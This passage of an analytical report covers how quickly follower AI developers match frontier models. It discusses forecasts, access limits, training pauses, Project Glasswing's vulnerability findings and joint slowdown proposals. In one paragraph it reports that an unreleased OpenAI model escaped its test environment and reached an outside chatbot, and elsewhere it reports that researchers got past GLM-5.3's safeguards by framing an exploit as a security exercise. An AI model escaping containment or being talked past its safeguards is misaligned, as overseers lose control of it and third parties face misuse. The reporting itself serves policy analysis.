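Most of the line's fall came from coding, where little of the lag was left to close, so there was no reason to expect the line to continue to zero. Dborin's alternative, a flat lag of just under five months across 18 measures, was closer but overestimated the lag by nearly two months. That comparison is imperfect because Raschka used a different index and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score may partly reflect recall of benchmark answers.

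scaling01's forecasts from July came with intervals, which makes them easier to score. The target was Mythos Preview's general capability, and the clock again started on 7 April.

| Forecast | Central date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, on its own trend | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai, on its own trend | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
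| All Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |

If passing Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same general capability, counts as a match, Moonshot achieved one with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That was three days before Moonshot's interval began and nearly eight weeks before the interval for all Chinese models began.

The intervals were too narrow because they covered only the uncertainty in the trend lines. scaling01 treated Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, though the estimate ranged from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, gaining those eight points takes seven months.

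Two more of scaling01's projections cannot be checked yet. On the Intelligence Index, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group would pass American ones late that year, but on the ECI, Chinese models would never catch up.

### How wide the range should be

Epoch AI's scores give four completed waits: 130, 217, 240 and 286 days. If the next wait comes from the same process as the past *n*, the chance that it falls between the shortest and the longest of them is

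(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1)

With four cases that is 60%. A forecaster would need 19 cases before the observed range became a 90% interval.

A standard method for small samples gives a wider range. It treats the logarithms of the waits as draws from one bell curve and allows for having only four of them. Its median estimate is about seven months, with a 50% chance of a wait between five and nine months and a 90% chance of one between three and 17. By this estimate, Amodei's range of six to 12 months would contain the actual wait only about half the time.

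Dividing and multiplying other central estimates by 2.4 also gives their 90% intervals. For the 9.5-month forecast for exploit building, the interval is four months to almost two years, which includes both Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3 and a match that has not happened yet.

Even that is probably too narrow at the long end. Kimi K3 was the model that caught up in two of the four cases, so the cases aren't independent. The sample also leaves out every frontier model that followers had not yet matched by September, and those may turn out to have the longest waits.

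## Judging what one developer gains by holding back

A developer that can estimate how soon followers will catch up can also estimate what it would gain by keeping a new capability to itself. The gain depends on what the developer holds back, because that determines what its rivals have to work from.

| Kind of restraint | Example from 2026 | What rivals can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | the knowledge that the skill is possible |
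| Delaying a release | OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's earlier models |
| Adding safeguards | Anthropic put filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5 | every output that the filters let through |
| Not training | OpenAI stopped some training runs in August and September | OpenAI's existing models, but nothing newer |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI first paused training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, then resumed some of it but kept its largest planned run on hold. It paused training again on 25 September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an agent had reached an outside chatbot through a hole in its isolated environment, and that OpenAI abandoned that training run.

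Three days later, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by 17 November, so customers waited about seven weeks at most.

Safeguards also slow a developer down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). If that applied to everything OpenAI runs, about 83% of its compute would be left for other work. Parrack's estimates imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so research would slow by about 9%, or a month a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything this way.

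### A simple model of the time gained

Limiting access buys time until the first rival offers a similar model without similar limits. If rival *i* needs *t*<sub>i</sub> months to do that, the window is

*W* = min(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub>)

Holding back gains a developer time only until the first rival catches up, so the gain shrinks as more developers compete. If each rival is independently equally likely to need any time between 4 and 12 months, the average wait for the first of *n* rivals is 4 + 8/(*n* + 1) months. That is eight months with one rival, six with three and five with seven.

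A pause in training works differently because it also removes what followers would have copied. Suppose followers normally make a month of progress each month and get a share *d* of it from the leader. If the leader pauses for *T* months, followers make only (1 − *d*)*T* months of progress, so the pause delays them by *d* × *T* months. It delays the leader by *T* months, so the lead shrinks by (1 − *d*)*T* months.

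Nobody has measured *d*, but we can guess it from Parrack's figures. If leaders do research 1.9 times as fast as followers would alone, and the lag still isn't growing, followers must get about 47% (1 − 1/1.9) of their progress from leaders.

The share probably varies by domain. The numbers below are invented to show how the two kinds of restraint compare.

| | Quickly copied skill | Slowly copied skill |
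|---|---|---|
| Followers arrive after | 3 months | 9 months |
| Share of their progress from the leader (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Time gained by limiting access | 3 months | 9 months |
| Delay to followers from a 6-month pause | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| Lead the leader loses in that pause | 2.4 months | 4.2 months |
| Time gained by limiting access if a closed rival sells a similar model after 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |

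Limiting access gains most for skills that are hard to copy. Pausing delays followers most where they depend heavily on the leader.

The formula for a pause overstates its effect in two ways. When the leader stops, followers still have several months of its earlier work to copy, so a short pause may not slow them until after the leader has started again. With *d* at 0.47, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would delay followers by about a week, some time in the winter. Followers can also copy another developer. Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on the Intelligence Index in October, so followers' dependence on either one is probably much lower than 47%.

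Earlier writers described the window without putting numbers on it. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that cheaper training lets more developers reach any given level of capability, while the leaders use the same savings to go further. The leaders therefore usually reach dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare for their spread. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls this time an *adaptation buffer*. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments and companies should use it to strengthen defences, since trying to stop the spread altogether would be intrusive and would probably fail.

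### When the nearest rival is another closed developer

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview, though discussion of Mythos Preview has focused on how soon a Chinese developer would match it. AISI counts both models as large jumps, but GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by 23 June OpenAI had a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

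| Event in 2026 | Time since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | under 4 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with filters | about 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber is ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks | 11 weeks or less |
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 18 weeks |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | about 20 weeks |

Which row marks the end of the window depends on what Anthropic wanted to prevent. If it wanted to keep the skill rare among AI developers, it had failed by June at the latest. If it wanted to keep the skill from anonymous criminals, the window stayed open longer, because OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its strongest exploit-building models.

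A closed rival with weaker filters can still shorten the window indirectly, because followers can train on its outputs instead, as Z.ai did when Fable's filters hindered it.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, Anthropic said it had not released models of this class because no developer, itself included, had strong enough safeguards against misuse. In June it released Fable 5 with filters on cyber requests, limiting what people could use the model for instead of who could use it.

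### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos Preview. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

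On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. According to its later tests, the first such model, GLM-5.3, arrived less than five months after the April announcement.

Finding a flaw helps nobody until someone fixes it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco don't appear in Anthropic's public record when they patch their own software, so outsiders can't count those fixes. One sign that there were many is Anthropic's report that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

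The record for open-source software is public and much worse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

| Date of the count | Flaws the model reported finding | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws only | 6,202 | 530 | 75 |
| 22 May, all flaws | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 202 |
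| 2 November | 37,966 | about 5,100 | 217 |

The first row and the total in the second come from Anthropic. The other two figures in the second row come from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 June, before Anthropic had updated its May record. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the last row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and KIberblick. The September count came days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so it shows roughly how far maintainers had got when the window closed. They had fixed about one in eleven of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and fewer than 1% of everything the model had flagged.

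The November count of 217 fixes may be too low. KIberblick notes that it includes only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic's wider count, which includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, stood at 629, still only 12% of the flaws reported. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has some interest in playing down a rival source, just as Anthropic has an interest in the project's success.

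The bottleneck was people's capacity to review the flaws. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl went through 34 of these reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. In the spring, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

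A longer window would probably have achieved little for these projects. Between September and November, the number of flaws the model reported finding grew by almost 12,000, but the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. At that rate, another two months of secrecy would have added just 15 more. The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. Still, funding reviewers and maintainers would probably have improved safety more than extra time.

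It is also unclear how many of the fixes depended on withholding the model. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders patched the important flaws in time.

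A head start gave Firefox only limited protection, even though Mozilla was well prepared. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview in the spring, yet in the autumn Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to compromise every Firefox release they tried. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched only after the researchers reported it in October. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, and the benefit of that faster schedule may last longer than that of any single batch of fixes.

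### Z.ai's two-week delay

A follower can also lengthen the window by holding back, because the window closes when the first unrestricted model arrives. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it, selling the model as a service in the meantime. The delay increased the time between Mythos Preview and a comparable open-weight model from 129 days to about 143, or about a tenth.

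Two weeks is also the average time that Anthropic says maintainers take to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A project that learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement could just about have patched it before the weights came out. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model, and according to Axios, the company claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai hasn't shown how many of those flaws maintainers fixed in the two weeks.

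The delay seems to have done less for the model's safeguards. Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that their Firefox attack was a security exercise, and neither the model nor any company hosting it, including Z.ai, refused or stepped in. Anthropic's researchers also found the model's protections easy to bypass.

The delay probably didn't hurt Z.ai much. Its shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, according to KrASIA, but they had risen more than 2,000% between January and late June, and they may have fallen because investors expected more from the model.

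### The case against holding back

The most common objection to holding back is that somebody else will release the capability anyway, with weaker protections. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the model to worry about is the one criminals can run privately, where no developer can watch them or ban their accounts. GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos Preview, so on this view an attacker doesn't need the best model. Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises governments to plan for a world in which anyone can run a model at Mythos's level on a desk, and to concentrate on securing their systems.

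Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that most ideas for AI safety assume that a few companies control access to their models, and that open weights break this assumption.

Restraint can also hurt defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, so at most about one in a thousand had them. Filters on public models cause a similar problem. According to Axios, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after its break-in because the American models' guardrails had blocked its requests for help with the investigation.

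Another objection is that a developer may lose influence if it falls behind. A company at the frontier can show that careful development sells, advise governments and set the standard that customers expect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a version of this argument as a reason for building AI in the first place, since not building it might leave it to authoritarian governments. The pressure to keep up is greater for a company that is already struggling. OpenAI's August pause came while investors were complaining about its growth. 刘 reports that its revenue had reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion.

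Restraint may not even earn a developer much trust, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it is genuine. Some readers of OpenAI's announcement suspected marketing, and others wondered whether laboratories would start calling any failed training run a safety pause.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a broader argument against stopping. Building superintelligence costs less every year, they wrote, and the number of developers able to try keeps rising. Preventing it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail.

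These objections are strongest against restraint meant to be permanent. They show that followers will reach the same capability, which a developer holding back to gain five months already accepts. The one clear case also gives little support to the worry that holding back reduces a developer's influence. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, yet its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July and its models led the Intelligence Index in November. But a company that stopped training altogether would risk far more than one that withholds a single model while selling others.

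### The case for holding back

Even a short window is useful to a defender that can act quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release, more than the open-source ledger records after seven months. The first few weeks are probably the most useful, because large software companies with their own security teams can patch at once, while a volunteer project may need months.

Followers also slow down somewhat when the leader does, and at least one leader seems to believe this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company could also give that reason to hide something embarrassing, but METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions.

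Followers can't distill a model that the public can't query. Lambert estimates that distillation saves a follower a few months in a domain, so withholding a model might lengthen the lag by up to that much. The gain is smaller when the follower has another good model to distill from, as Z.ai had for GLM-5.3. Withholding a model helps most when it is far ahead of every other model on sale, which is rare.

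Norms matter more in the model than they first seem to, because the window lasts until the first rival without similar limits catches up. Each rival that adopts limits drops out of the calculation. In the earlier example with seven rivals, the average window was five months. If four of them followed the leader's practice, it would be six. The gain from persuading more than half the field is small because so much depends on the last few holdouts.

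Some practices appear to have spread. Z.ai's "trusted access" programme came four months after Glasswing began and had the same basic design, and Moonshot and DeepSeek have set limits of their own. Imitation is one explanation, but government pressure would produce the same behaviour.

### Clauses that follow a rival down

Norms can also weaken, since several developers have written rules that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic included a similar provision in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, reasoning that its own contribution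 to a danger would be small if another developer was already creating it.

The restraint model supports that reasoning up to a point. Once a rival has released the same capability without limits, a developer gains no more time by restricting access. But a developer can usually argue that a rival is close, and if every developer has such a clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The clauses also make less sense for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, because a rival's reckless release doesn't make it any safer for a developer to lose control of its own agents.

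*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the pressure behind these clauses. Each team chooses how much care to take, taking less makes it faster, and the first to finish wins. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can better information, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

### Proposals to slow down together

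Many people inside the companies want to stop racing but don't think one company can do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

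If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped, their lead would last far longer than the few weeks one company can expect from stopping alone, because followers would have no other frontier model to copy and no closed rival would fill the gap. Suppose followers are six months behind and get 47% of their progress from the leaders. If they slowed down at once, the joint lead would last about 11 months. If they had enough earlier work to keep copying at full speed, it would last six months. A joint stop by these three companies would not require China's agreement.

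In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace the same month. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The suspicion is reasonable, since a general slowdown would help preserve Anthropic's lead, but only a company with a lead can slow down first without falling behind.

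Two months later, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a given *pre-training loss* until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pre-training loss measures how well a base model predicts text. For each token in a sample, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The model's loss is the average over the sample, and its *perplexity* is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

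In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman want developers to share a cap on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen it as safety techniques improve. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and they think every frontier lab should make the same commitment.

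Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomes a shared measure. But Kaplan argues that loss alone would be a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, developers could game it, and capping it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. The two models share a base model, so they have the same pre-training loss, and a limit on pre-training loss that allowed GLM-5.2 would also have allowed GLM-5.3.

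Any shared limit also needs verification. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. METR's experience shows why this is difficult, because the details that would convince an outsider are often the ones that would help a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' result adds another worry, since published loss curves show each developer how close its rivals are. That information would help catch cheating under a binding agreement, but it might speed up the race without one.

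The other gap in these proposals is how to handle followers. A cap would stop the American leaders first, and Chinese developers would reach it some months later and could then choose whether to exceed it. Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, for a US standards body that would test frontier models up to 30 days before release, first voluntarily and later perhaps by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also turns to legislation. A law could bind every developer that sells in the United States, but it couldn't recall weights already published abroad.
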